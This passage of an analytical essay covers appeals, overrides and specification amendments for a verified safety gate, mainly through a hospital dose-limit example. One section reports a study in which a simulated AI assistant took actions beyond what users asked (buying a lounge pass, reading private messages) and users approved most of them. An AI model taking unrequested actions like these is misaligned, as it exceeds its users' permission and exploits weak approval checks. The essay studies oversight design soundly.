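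Explanations can make a review worse. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a study of automated review in baseball, cites an experiment by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. When given a long list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. A hospital that measured only review speed and its pharmacists' confidence would have considered this interface a success.

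*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gave cited answers to people checking whether a creditor's paperwork met the legal requirements for winning a case that the debtor did not contest. It raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed when the creditor wrote off the debt. Checking a balance against a document is a lot like checking whether a nurse returned a dose, so a similar tool could help with errors of fact, but deciding whether the patient's present illness has reduced their tolerance is a different sort of task.

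None of these experiments reproduces an appeal, in which the reviewer has usually heard from somebody who thinks the decision is wrong. A reviewer who hears a specific objection, such as "that dose never arrived", knows where to look. Appeal reviewers could therefore do better than the experiments suggest, as long as the patient knows enough to make the objection.

Pharmacists may also defer more to a verdict labeled "proved" than to ordinary AI advice, but the experiments above don't settle this because they used fallible advice without proofs. A hospital would be unwise to assume that the label is harmless, since a pharmacist may reasonably trust the proof that 120 exceeds 90 and then extend that trust to the claim that 120 mg is dangerous, which nobody has proved. A more careful label would be "exceeds the 90 mg limit; tolerance not considered". The hospital could test the two labels by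 giving pharmacists the same set of correct and false refusals with one label or the other, and counting how many false refusals they reverse and how many dangerous orders they release. The careful label would be no improvement if it only made pharmacists release more orders, safe and dangerous alike.

### Who appeals and who decides

Both the doctor and the patient should be able to appeal. Allowing only the doctor to appeal would be simpler, and doctors know which evidence matters and can reach the pharmacy quickly. But a busy doctor may just prescribe 90 mg, leaving nobody to appeal for the patient. Patients should also be able to ask a relative or patient advocate to appeal for them, which is particularly important if they are confused, in severe pain or unable to speak the local language.

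When a refusal affects thousands of people, individual appeals would mostly repeat each other. If a gate blocks a switching operation, a local council or consumer organisation could file one appeal for all the households the substation supplies. Groups are also well placed to challenge a rule, as participants in the Amsterdam interviews expected. But people should still be able to appeal without a group, because forming one takes time and a household with a ventilator at home has circumstances its neighbours don't share.

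The best reviewer depends on the objection. If a nurse has corrected the record, the gate can repeat the check, and a human would only add delay. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* studies a baseball system that also uses a machine as the final reviewer. Its automated ruling can overturn a human umpire's call, which makes sense for a question that measurement can settle. If the objection is about the purpose of the limit, a pharmacist or doctor who knows the drug should review it, with somebody on call who can read the verifier's log.

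It helps if the patient can speak to the reviewer. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a study in which participants helped to design appeals, includes real-time communication among its ideas. A form contains only the questions its author thought of, whereas a pharmacist who hears "I take it for my back" can ask who prescribed it. But conversations take staff time and favour articulate people.

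The people who wrote the specification know why each limit is there, which is a reason to let them review appeals. Perhaps they chose 90 mg because of an interaction with another drug that the duty pharmacist has overlooked. But people tend to defend their own work, and they may read a missing exception as a deliberate choice. A sensible compromise is for them to write down the reason for each limit in advance and for somebody else to decide the appeal. One participant in the Amsterdam interviews asked for much the same thing, a third party who was equally well informed but hadn't built the system.

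A hospital pharmacist may be independent of the company that wrote the specification but still works for the hospital, which might prefer undertreated pain to a lawsuit over an overdose. An outside reviewer would avoid that pressure but would rarely be available at midnight. The hospital could use its own pharmacist for the first review and let the patient appeal to an outside body afterwards. The outside review would come too late for that night's dose, but the possibility of it would give the pharmacist a reason to take the first appeal seriously.

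### Evidence and the burden of proof

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics, raises the question of whether a human reviewer should be able to rely on the information that the algorithm used. For a gate, the reviewer must be able to, because they need the order and the doses already given. They also need information that the gate did not have, because somebody who sees only *d* = 0, *a* = 120 and the limit has no basis for a different answer.

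What the reviewer sees first may also matter. The pharmacist could read the doctor's order, the patient's history and the patient's objection, record a provisional view, and only then see the gate's result and the reason for the limit. This should reduce the temptation to justify the gate's result. It is slower, and the pharmacist may form an opinion before learning about a danger that the limit was designed to prevent, so the final decision has to come after both stages. If the provisional view conflicts with the gate's result, a second pharmacist could review the case. This would waste time when the appeal concerns a simple error of fact.

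A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The gate already puts the burden on whoever wants the action, since it refuses anything without a proof. If the appeal did the same, a patient with no old prescriptions would lose no matter how tolerant they were. Putting the whole burden on the hospital would mean releasing 120 mg whenever nobody could show it was dangerous, and would give up much of the protection the limit provides.

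The hospital can avoid both results by separating the search for evidence from the decision about safety. The patient only has to say something specific enough to look into, such as "Dr Lind's clinic has given me 120 mg for three years". The hospital then has to search its own files and ring the clinic. The pharmacist should release the drug only if the evidence makes the dose acceptably safe. A patient whose records no longer exist may still lose, but not for failing to find documents the hospital could have found.

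It is especially hard to prove that something didn't happen. In the Amsterdam interviews, participants worried most about being accused of renting out a home they had never rented out. A patient who has to show that there are no tablets at home has the same problem. The hospital could accept the patient's statement for a drug with a wide safety margin and ask for a blood test or a relative's confirmation for a dangerous one.

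People also can't meet a burden of proof if the institution hides the rule. *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (Pursuit, University of Melbourne, 2021) describes a case that seven Houston teachers and their union brought over an algorithm that scored teachers' performance. The teachers argued that they couldn't "meaningfully challenge" their dismissals because the algorithm's maker treated its equations, source code and assumptions as trade secrets. If a hospital's supplier insists on the same secrecy, the hospital should have to defend the refusal using only material that the patient or an independent reviewer may see.

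If the verifier times out before deciding on an order, the patient has no finding to rebut, so the operator should have to either run the verifier for longer or have a clinician assess the order from the beginning.

### Deadlines and remedies

The deadline should depend on when the harm occurs. A patient whose dose is due at 20:00 needs an answer before then, while a loan applicant can usually wait a few days. A very short deadline is risky, because a hurried pharmacist is more likely to uphold the gate's refusal without examining it, or to release a drug without checking for other illnesses.

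The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an appeal in time. If the drug were released automatically, a staff shortage could override a safety limit. Leaving the refusal in place would reward the hospital for being slow. A better option is to pass the case automatically to a more senior clinician and record the missed deadline where managers can see it. If even a prompt review would come too late, somebody may have to approve the drug before the review.

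After a successful appeal, staff can correct the record or a pharmacist can grant an override, depending on the error. But releasing the drug doesn't make up for a night the patient has already spent in pain, and the hospital may only be able to offer an apology or compensation. Compensation also gives the operator a financial reason to prevent false refusals, though it might make staff more reluctant to admit making one.

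The patient will need the drug again tomorrow. One participant in the Amsterdam interviews suggested that the system should stop flagging a person once a reviewer has found an accusation against them to be false. A permanent exemption from a dose limit would be too generous, because a patient's tolerance can fall after a few weeks without the drug. The hospital could keep the reviewer's finding in the patient's record, with an expiry date, so that the next pharmacist can decide in a minute without repeating the review.

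### How much review a refusal deserves

A hospital can't hold a full hearing on every blocked order, and most patients wouldn't want one. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws ideas for appeals against algorithms from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. American law has a well-known test for how much procedure a decision requires.

The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him an oral hearing. The US Supreme Court weighed three things:

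- the importance of what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interests, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The Court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because such decisions relied largely on written medical reports, so an oral hearing would add less than in a dispute about somebody's honesty. Another reason was that Eldridge would receive back payments if he won. The test binds American public authorities, but a private hospital or bank would use it only as a guide.

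Under this test, the patient on 120 mg has a stronger claim to an early review than Eldridge had, because no later payment can undo a night of untreated pain. The risk of error is also high for patients with a long history of tolerance, because the gate doesn't take it into account, and a pharmacist can check that history in a few minutes. The refused borrower can usually wait for a written review, unless waiting would mean losing a house to another buyer. A quick automated review might be enough for the researcher whose chatbot declined to write code, with a human reviewer for people who lose their accounts.

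An operator can do some of this weighing with numbers. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs the person €1,000, that 10% of refusals of a certain kind are wrongful, and that a €40 review would catch 80% of the wrongful ones. The review lowers the chance of a wrongful loss by 8 percentage points, so it saves 0.08 × €1,000 = €80 on average, twice what it costs. If only 2% of the refusals were wrongful, the same review would save €16 on average, less than it costs. An operator that knows which rules cause the most wrongful refusals could reserve its most careful reviews for those rules.

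For a safety gate, the most serious omission from this sum is the harm from wrongly allowing an action. Suppose that one review in 1,000 releases something it should have blocked, at a cost of €50,000. That adds an expected loss of €50 per review, which brings the total cost to €90, more than the €80 benefit. The calculation is very sensitive to rare disasters whose probability nobody knows well, so a hospital should not rely on it for drugs that can kill.

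The sum also leaves out who pays. The hospital spends the €40 and the patient gains the €80, so a hospital that looks only at its own budget won't offer the review. A loss of €1,000 is much worse for somebody with no savings, and pain has no obvious price. A review that reveals a missing exception can also help later patients, who aren't counted in the sum. If the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment are typical, people want the chance to appeal about as much when errors are rare as when they are common, so a calculation based on errors can't account for this wish.

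## Urgent cases and overrides

A patient whose dose is due at 20:00 gains little from winning an appeal at midnight, and nobody can undo a stroke that happens while a doctor waits for an answer. In such cases, somebody needs the power to act before the review ends. An override is a person's permission for one blocked action and does not change the specification. It can prevent the harm of a wrong refusal, but the action goes ahead without a proof.

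### When refusing is more dangerous

A fail-closed gate treats refusal as the safe default. This makes sense when an agent proposes to delete files, because refusing leaves them in place. It makes less sense in a hospital. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, notes that most safety-critical systems deny access when in doubt, but health care allows it because treating patients safely matters more than protecting their privacy. A dose limit is a harder case because either allowing or refusing the drug could harm the patient.

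A world model can represent this by treating refusal as an action with its own consequences. Suppose an undecided order, like the earlier one, has a 0.02% to 0.4% chance of causing serious harm, against a limit of 0.1%, and the model estimates a 1% to 3% chance of serious harm from missing the dose. The highest estimate for dispensing is lower than the lowest estimate for refusing, so dispensing is safer wherever the true figures fall within those ranges. The verifier can prove this even though it can't prove that the order meets the 0.1% limit.

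Let *U*(*a*) be the highest chance of harm that the model allows if the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and let *L*(*r*) be the lowest if it refuses. The gate could approve the order if *U*(*a*) ≤ 0.1% or *U*(*a*) < *L*(*r*).

The second condition could let through some very dangerous orders. If refusing carried at least a 20% chance of serious harm, the gate would allow an order with a 19% chance. The order should therefore have to be safer than every other option the pharmacy has, such as dispensing 90 mg or a different drug, and not just safer than refusing. If missing the dose carried a risk of between 0.2% and 2%, the ranges would overlap and the gate would again have no proof either way. Weighing pain against the risk of an overdose also takes a value judgment, which the modellers shouldn't make alone.

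Even a good model will leave out some emergencies, so a hospital would still need overrides.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Some hospital software already blocks orders much as a gate would. A "hard stop" is an alert that blocks a prescription until the doctor takes a further step, usually a call to the pharmacy. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of one at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept doing it.

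In August 2006, the investigators randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners to this existing practice or to a new alert that blocked the second drug. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the doctor should contact the pharmacy. Doctors could also get past the alert without a pharmacist by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did this only seven times.

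The alert changed what doctors prescribed. Doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect declined after the first three months, but the groups still differed at the end. These figures measure orders, not bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

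The harms were delays in treatment. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The investigators found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. The university's research ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

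There were thousands of prescriptions, but the alerts in the intervention group involved only 52 patients. If all four patients were among those 52, the alert delayed or prevented necessary treatment for about one in 13 of them.

The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It included instructions for doctors who needed the antibiotic urgently, but its only instruction for doctors ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. Doctors could still get an override by ringing the pharmacy, but the patients waited anyway. A hospital with a gate should therefore put the urgent route on the same screen as the refusal, for every drug the gate can block.

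The trial is fairly good evidence about orders that a gate refutes, because a doctor faces much the same obstacle whether the software has matched two drug names or proved a theorem. It provides no evidence about orders that a verifier leaves undecided. It also covered only one pair of drugs and recorded so few delays that their true rate could be much higher or lower.

Later research suggests that the problem was not unique to Philadelphia. A systematic review of hard stops found that they worked better than alerts doctors could dismiss in three of the four studies that compared them. However, eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including delays to care and staff avoiding the blocked workflow. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of prescribing alerts, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In one of the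 exceptions, surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Counting only overdoses would miss this kind of harm.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long experience with overrides for access to patient records. The software normally shows a record only to staff whose role gives them a reason to see it, but patients move between wards and emergencies happen, so staff can usually open a blocked record by giving a reason. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

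*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures from a Norwegian study, apparently this one. Staff had used the exception route to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had used it. The first figure includes any record opened by exception even once, including one that staff also opened twenty times in the normal way, so it isn't the share of all accesses that were exceptions. Hystad reports a figure closer to that share from another Norwegian hospital, Rikshospitalet, where exceptions accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened.

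Probably few of these were emergencies. Hystad distinguishes an emergency route, which staff should hardly ever need, from a general route for legitimate everyday access that the rules did not anticipate. The 15% figure concerns the general route. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, concludes that access rules should follow the course of a patient's care, which is often unpredictable. On this view, exceptions were frequent because the rules matched the hospital's departments more closely than the work its staff did.

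If doctors often override the 90 mg limit, the limit may likewise be a poor description of safe prescribing, or doctors may be overriding it because doing so is easy. Somebody has to examine a sample of the overrides to find out which, because counting them isn't enough. Suppose doctors override the limit 40 times in a month. If an independent pharmacist agrees with 38 of those overrides, the limit is probably too strict, and its owner should consider amending it. If the pharmacist agrees with only 15, the hospital should make overrides harder to get.

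*Experience-based access management* proposes using logs to model the gap between the access that professional and legal standards would permit and the access that the software enforces. Rostad and Edsberg suggest that the reasons staff enter when they use exceptions could help designers write better rules. But these reasons are not always reliable. According to Hystad, a third of the people who used exceptions most often at Rikshospitalet did not deliberately choose from the list of reasons.

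Frequent overrides also make the remaining refusals less effective. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that large numbers of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones. A doctor who has correctly overridden a dose limit thirty times may not look closely at the next refusal.

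### Who can override, and how quickly

The fastest option is to let the doctor override the refusal and have somebody audit the decision later. This suits an emergency in which even a phone call would take too long. However, asking the doctor to confirm the override adds little, because the doctor has already decided that the order is right.

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that such a question can be weak. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 35 first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For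 each kind of action, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, never do it, or ask.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most requests. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them. In 24 of the 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, they approved it when asked. They spent an average of about nine seconds on each decision.

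The group with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in a group that had to approve every action and 46% in a group where an AI model decided which actions needed approval. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people in the first group were never asked about actions that their own rules had already allowed or blocked. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, either. For example, all 31 people who were asked about an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it. The participants also had no real money or data at stake, and a doctor would be trained and accountable. Still, a hospital would be unwise to treat a doctor's click on "override" as a safety check.

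Later audits can discourage careless overrides, but only if someone has time to do them. Hystad reports that staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the general exception route 54,096 times in one month. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 1,800 hours, or a month's full-time work for eleven people. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated such logs, concludes that a large hospital could not audit them completely and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job. A gate with 20 overrides a year would not have this problem. But an audit can't reverse an overdose, so it protects later patients more than the one who received the drug.

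Requiring two people to approve an override prevents some mistakes. Suppose each approver would wrongly release 20% of dangerous orders and correctly release 90% of safe ones. If they decide independently, both will approve only 4% of the dangerous orders, but also only 81% of the safe ones. The benefit shrinks if the second person sees the first approval and goes along with it, so each should record a decision before seeing the other's. Finding a second person at night may also take longer than the patient can wait, so this option suits drugs that can kill better than routine disputes about a dose.

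Asking a duty reviewer, such as a pharmacist who must answer within fifteen minutes, is slower than letting the doctor override the refusal, but it brings in someone who did not write the order. The Philadelphia trial shows that a number to call helps only if doctors know about it and use it. The software could page the pharmacist automatically whenever it refuses a dose due within the hour.

Staff can sometimes choose an action that they can stop or reverse. The pharmacy could dispense the 90 mg that the gate allows and, with an override, give the remaining 30 mg in three portions, with a nurse checking the patient before each. The nurse can't undo a portion already taken but can withhold the next. An electricity company could reconnect a group of houses for an hour and disconnect them if a cable overheats. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can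 cancel. However, the action goes ahead if nobody responds, so a countdown suits a message waiting in an outbox much better than a drug.

Before relying on reversal, the operator needs evidence that it works. Ideally, the verifier would prove that the system can return to a safe state from every state the temporary action could lead to. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot control layer that can interrupt an action, undo it or hand control to a human. Across 1,000 randomized trials, recovery succeeded about 91% of the time, but when conditions changed during an action, the robot still continued unsafely in 22% of cases. Everything in the trials was simulated, including the human approvals, so they don't show whether real people would approve the right actions.

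A hospital would probably need both pharmacist review and emergency overrides. While the duty pharmacist reviews the order for 120 mg, the patient can have 90 mg. If waiting even fifteen minutes could cause serious harm, the doctor should be able to override alone, unless the drug is so dangerous that a second clinician must agree.

### What remains of the guarantee

Suppose the gate guarantees that the actions it allows have at most a 0.0001 chance of causing a serious accident in a year, or one in 10,000. During the year, clinicians also grant 20 overrides, each with at most a 0.001 chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the combined risk is at most

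0.0001 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.0201.

This is about 2%, or 201 times the gate's own bound, and overrides account for more than 99% of it. Making the gate ten times safer would lower the total only to 0.02001, while halving the number of overrides would lower it to 0.0101. When overrides are this common, spending money on better overrides will probably improve safety more than spending it on a stronger proof.

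The sum doesn't require the accidents to be independent. If they were, the combined risk would be slightly lower, about 0.0199. It does depend on several other assumptions:

- the world model is accurate enough for the gate's bound to hold in reality;
- both figures refer to the same kinds of accident;
- there are no more than 20 overrides in the year;
- each override carries a risk of at most 0.001, whatever has happened before it;
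- the gate's bound still holds for the actions that follow an override.

The last assumption can easily fail. A proof about a patient's evening dose might assume that the patient has had no more than 90 mg that day. After an override for 120 mg, that is false and the proof no longer applies. The gate therefore has to record what was actually dispensed, and the verifier has to check later actions using that amount.

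The figure of 0.001 is also hard to justify. The gate's bound comes from a proof, but the risk of an override is usually a clinician's estimate, which would take a long time to check. If a hospital sees no accidents in *n* comparable and independent overrides, it can be about 95% confident that the risk of each is below 3/*n*. To show that the risk is below 0.001, it would need about 3,000 overrides without an accident, which would take 150 years at 20 a year.

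A better way to limit the risk is to override as little of the specification as possible. The order for 120 mg conflicts only with the daily limit, so the clinician can lift that one condition while the verifier still checks for allergies and drug interactions. The permission should also apply only to this dose for this patient, so that a mistaken override can't release the drug to another patient, and it should expire if nobody uses it within, say, an hour.

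The hospital could also set a yearly budget for overrides. If it wanted the combined risk to stay below 0.001, 0.0009 would remain after the gate's share, which isn't enough for even one override at a risk of 0.001. With 20 overrides, each could carry a risk of at most 0.000045. But refusing the twenty-first patient because the first twenty used up the budget would be arbitrary, since that patient may have the most urgent case. It would be better if exceeding the budget led the hospital's managers to look into why clinicians need so many overrides.

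The sum includes only accidents caused by acting. Suppose each of the 20 patients had a 2% chance of serious harm without the drug. Refusing the drug to all 20 would cause 0.4 serious harms on average, compared with at most 0.02 from the overrides. Patients would be worse off without overrides, even though the hospital's formal guarantee would look 201 times better.

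## Correcting the specification after a successful challenge

If a pharmacist overrides the refusal of 120 mg, the gate will still refuse that dose for the next patient who tolerates it, and that patient may not think to appeal. To prevent this, the hospital has to amend the specification. An amendment applies to every later order, including kinds nobody has considered, so the hospital needs a way to correct the error without allowing the overdoses the limit is there to stop.

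### Deciding whether to amend

Many successful appeals need no amendment, because the error was in the record, the agent's reading of the order or the world model. An amendment makes sense when the clause itself caused the wrong refusal and will probably cause more. One way to check is to describe the patient without naming them, for instance as "a monitored patient with confirmed tolerance to the dose ordered", and ask whether the gate should allow the order for anyone who fits. If the pharmacists can't agree on a description, or if it would fit only one patient in ten years, overrides are probably safer than a new clause.

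Tools that repair specifications mostly leave people to decide where the fault lies. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026), which concerns software that controls physical equipment, assumes that engineers have already decided that the requirement is wrong rather than the system. *AuXSpec* (2026), in which language models write formal specifications for programs, does let the model repairing a section thought to be faulty report that the fault is in a different section. Anyone who drafts an amendment to a hospital's specification should also be able to report this.

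The pharmacist who hears the appeal should leave amending the specification to a body with more time and a wider range of knowledge, such as a medicines committee that includes a pharmacologist, a modeller and somebody who has taken the drug. The pharmacist has one patient to think about and must answer before the 20:00 dose, but the amendment will affect thousands of patients who have no part in the appeal. Separating the two decisions also helps the patient, because the pharmacist can release one dose without worrying about setting a rule for everybody.

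The drawback is that the committee may do nothing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has the same problem. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, but Meta decides whether to adopt any recommendations the Board makes about the underlying rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes the Board as a quasi-judicial body that gives reasons and aspires to set precedents. He also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek for the view that prominent oversight bodies have improved transparency, but that dependence on the company can limit their independence, their access to data and what happens after they rule.

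A hospital could reduce this problem by requiring the committee to answer every referral by a fixed date, either with an amendment or with its reasons for keeping the clause. Abiri proposes a similar duty to respond when people petition for a change to an AI system's rules.

### Why fixes tend to allow too much

System administrators often have to change access settings because a user has been wrongly refused, for example when trying to open a file. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) found that the change often gives people more access than they need. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that administrators introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of that study's cases. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, so they may overrepresent administrators who were stuck.

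Xu and co-authors blame trial and error. Error messages often don't explain what caused the refusal, so administrators try one change after another until the request goes through. Shen and colleagues mention a question about the Apache web server whose most popular answer was to turn off access control completely. They also point out that users complain when they can't get in but rarely about having too much access, so an excessive permission may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

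Appeals against a gate have the same imbalance, so a hospital that changes its limits only after appeals will steadily loosen them, even if each change seems reasonable at the time.

Shen and colleagues built a tool that tries out changes to the settings and shows the administrator several ways to allow the request. Each option grants as little extra access as possible, and the tool lists how each would affect the rest of the system. In one example, a volunteer needs to read applications from 2021. A separate rule for the 2021 folder would be enough, while the easier fixes, adding her to the staff group or opening the applications from every year, would give her more access than she needs. When 20 people worked on five real problems, the tool reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and cut diagnosis time by 62%.

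That was a small study, and it is easier to say what Alice needs than what dose a patient needs. The result is still a good reason to show the medicines committee several possible amendments, along with everything else each would allow. A committee that sees only one proposal may accept it because it solves the patient's problem.

### The conditions for an amendment

The committee first has to state the upheld case formally. Because *d* and *a* would be the same for a new patient whose doctor mistyped the dose, the committee needs two more facts: *t*, the daily dose a pharmacist has confirmed the patient is tolerant to, and *m*, whether nurses are monitoring the patient. The upheld case is then *d* = 0, *a* = 120, *t* = 120, *m* = yes.

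New facts need reliable sources. If the prescribing doctor could enter *t*, a typing error could allow a dangerous dose, and the proof would still be valid. The gate should treat *t* as zero unless a pharmacist has confirmed it within the past week or so.

Let *S* be the present specification, *S*′ the amended one and *W* the world model. Let *v*(*x*) be the verdict in an earlier decided case *x*. An acceptable amendment has to meet these conditions:

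- *S*′ permits the upheld case.
- *W* and *S*′ together entail every protected invariant, which is a property that every amended specification must still be proved to guarantee.
- *S*′(*x*) = *v*(*x*) for every earlier decided case *x*, unless the committee expressly overrules that case.

The verifier checks each invariant by searching for a counterexample, as it does for a single order. The committee should run the upheld case through the gate, because a clause might permit 120 mg but be so complicated that the verifier runs out of time, and the gate would then refuse the patient's order again.

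Sometimes no amendment can meet all the conditions. If giving this patient 120 mg would break an invariant, any amendment that permits it breaks the invariant too. Either the pharmacist made a mistake, or the world model or the invariant is wrong. The committee has to find out which before it changes the limit.

More often, several amendments will pass. The committee should then prefer the one whose *S*′ allows the fewest other actions that *S* refuses. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a solver can compare two policies by searching in each direction for a request that one allows and the other refuses. If it finds such requests in only one direction, the policy that allows them is strictly more permissive. If it finds them in both, the policies are incomparable, although another tool can count how many requests each allows.

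### Searching for an amendment

To see how a search works, suppose the pharmacy's world model contains these invented figures. A daily total of 100 mg could seriously harm a patient with no confirmed tolerance. For a patient with confirmed tolerance to *t* mg, the harmful amount is at least 1.1*t* mg, or 1.4*t* mg if nurses monitor the patient and can treat early signs of an overdose. The harmful amount is never below 100 mg. The protected invariant is that no patient's daily total reaches the harmful amount.

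Suppose also that reviewers have upheld two earlier refusals. One concerned 110 mg for a monitored patient who had never taken the drug. The other concerned a man who was used to 100 mg a day and wanted that dose for a weekend at home, where nobody would monitor him.

Engineers often use counterexample-guided synthesis to find a specification or a program. A tool proposes a candidate that gives the right answer in all the known cases, and a verifier looks for a case where it fails. If the verifier finds one, the tool adds it to the known cases and tries again. *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a tool that repairs software for logging in to websites. When a repair fails, the tool discards it and gives the counterexample to the language model that writes the next one.

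If people propose the candidates, the search at the pharmacy might go like this:

1. The committee proposes raising the limit to 120 mg for everyone. The verifier returns a new patient who receives 110 mg, which is more than the 100 mg that could cause harm.
2. The committee keeps the 90 mg limit but lets monitored patients with proven tolerance have up to 1.25 times their previous dose. That gives this patient up to 150 mg, safely below 1.4 × 120 = 168 mg. But if "previous dose" means yesterday's dose, the patient could have 150 mg today and 187.5 mg tomorrow, and the verifier returns this two-day sequence.
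3. The committee replaces yesterday's dose with *t*, the dose that the pharmacist confirmed. However many days pass, the patient can't have more than 150 mg unless a pharmacist confirms a higher *t*. The verifier finds no counterexample.

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) automates a loop of this kind for the policies that control access to data on Amazon's cloud service. An administrator lists requests that the policy must allow and requests that it must deny. A solver finds the statements in the policy that cause any wrong answers, a language model rewrites the policy, and the solver checks the result against the list. Hall and colleagues tested this on 282 faulty policies from a user forum, using requests they generated themselves. The method repaired policies more accurately than a version that gave the language model only the policy and the list.

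Two features of this design would be dangerous in a pharmacy. First, the solver checks only the listed requests, so a policy could pass even if it allowed every other request. An absurd rule such as "at most 90 mg, or exactly 120 mg" would give the right answer in the upheld case and both earlier ones. The invariant rules it out because it would let a new patient get 120 mg. Second, when the loop runs out of attempts, it returns the best policy so far, even if some answers are still wrong. A hospital in that position should keep the old specification and continue to use overrides.

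*AuXSpec* handles this better. If the only available repair would weaken the specification's meaning, the language model must leave the section unchanged and report that it found no faithful repair. But the hospital can't ban weakening altogether, because any amendment that allows someone more than 90 mg weakens the limit. The invariants determine how much weakening is acceptable.

The committee can compare a handful of candidate changes to a single dose limit by hand, but a larger specification would be harder to amend well. *Repairing Inconsistent XML Write-Access Control Policies* (2007) studies how to repair a contradictory policy on who may edit which parts of a document by removing as few permissions as possible. It proves that deciding whether a small enough repair exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large policy. An appeal usually requires adding a permission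 instead, but finding the smallest addition to hundreds of interacting clauses could well be just as hard.

### Choosing among the candidates

The table compares six amendments. The last column counts the daily totals above 90 mg that each amendment would newly allow, summed over all patients. The count assumes that 1,000 patients take drug X and that doses come in steps of 10 mg. It also assumes that 30 of the patients, including the one who appealed, have confirmed tolerance to 120 mg, and that nurses are monitoring 20 of those 30.

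| Amendment | Permits the upheld case? | Keeps the invariant? | Preserves earlier decisions? | Newly permitted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mg for this patient, permanently | Yes | No: the patient could return after losing tolerance | Yes | 3 |
| 120 mg for this patient, during this stay | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 120 mg for everyone | Yes | No: 110 mg could harm a new patient | No: it allows both refused orders | 3,000 |
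| The confirmed dose for tolerant patients, monitored or not | Yes | Yes | No: it allows the weekend order | 90 |
| The confirmed dose for monitored, tolerant patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| Up to 1.25 times the confirmed dose for monitored, tolerant patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | 120 |

Three amendments meet all the conditions. The exception for this patient's stay permits the fewest new totals, but it is just an override written into the specification, and the next tolerant patient would have to appeal again. Choosing the amendment that permits the least therefore works only if the committee first rules out clauses that name a patient and requires amendments to rely on medical facts that could apply to others.

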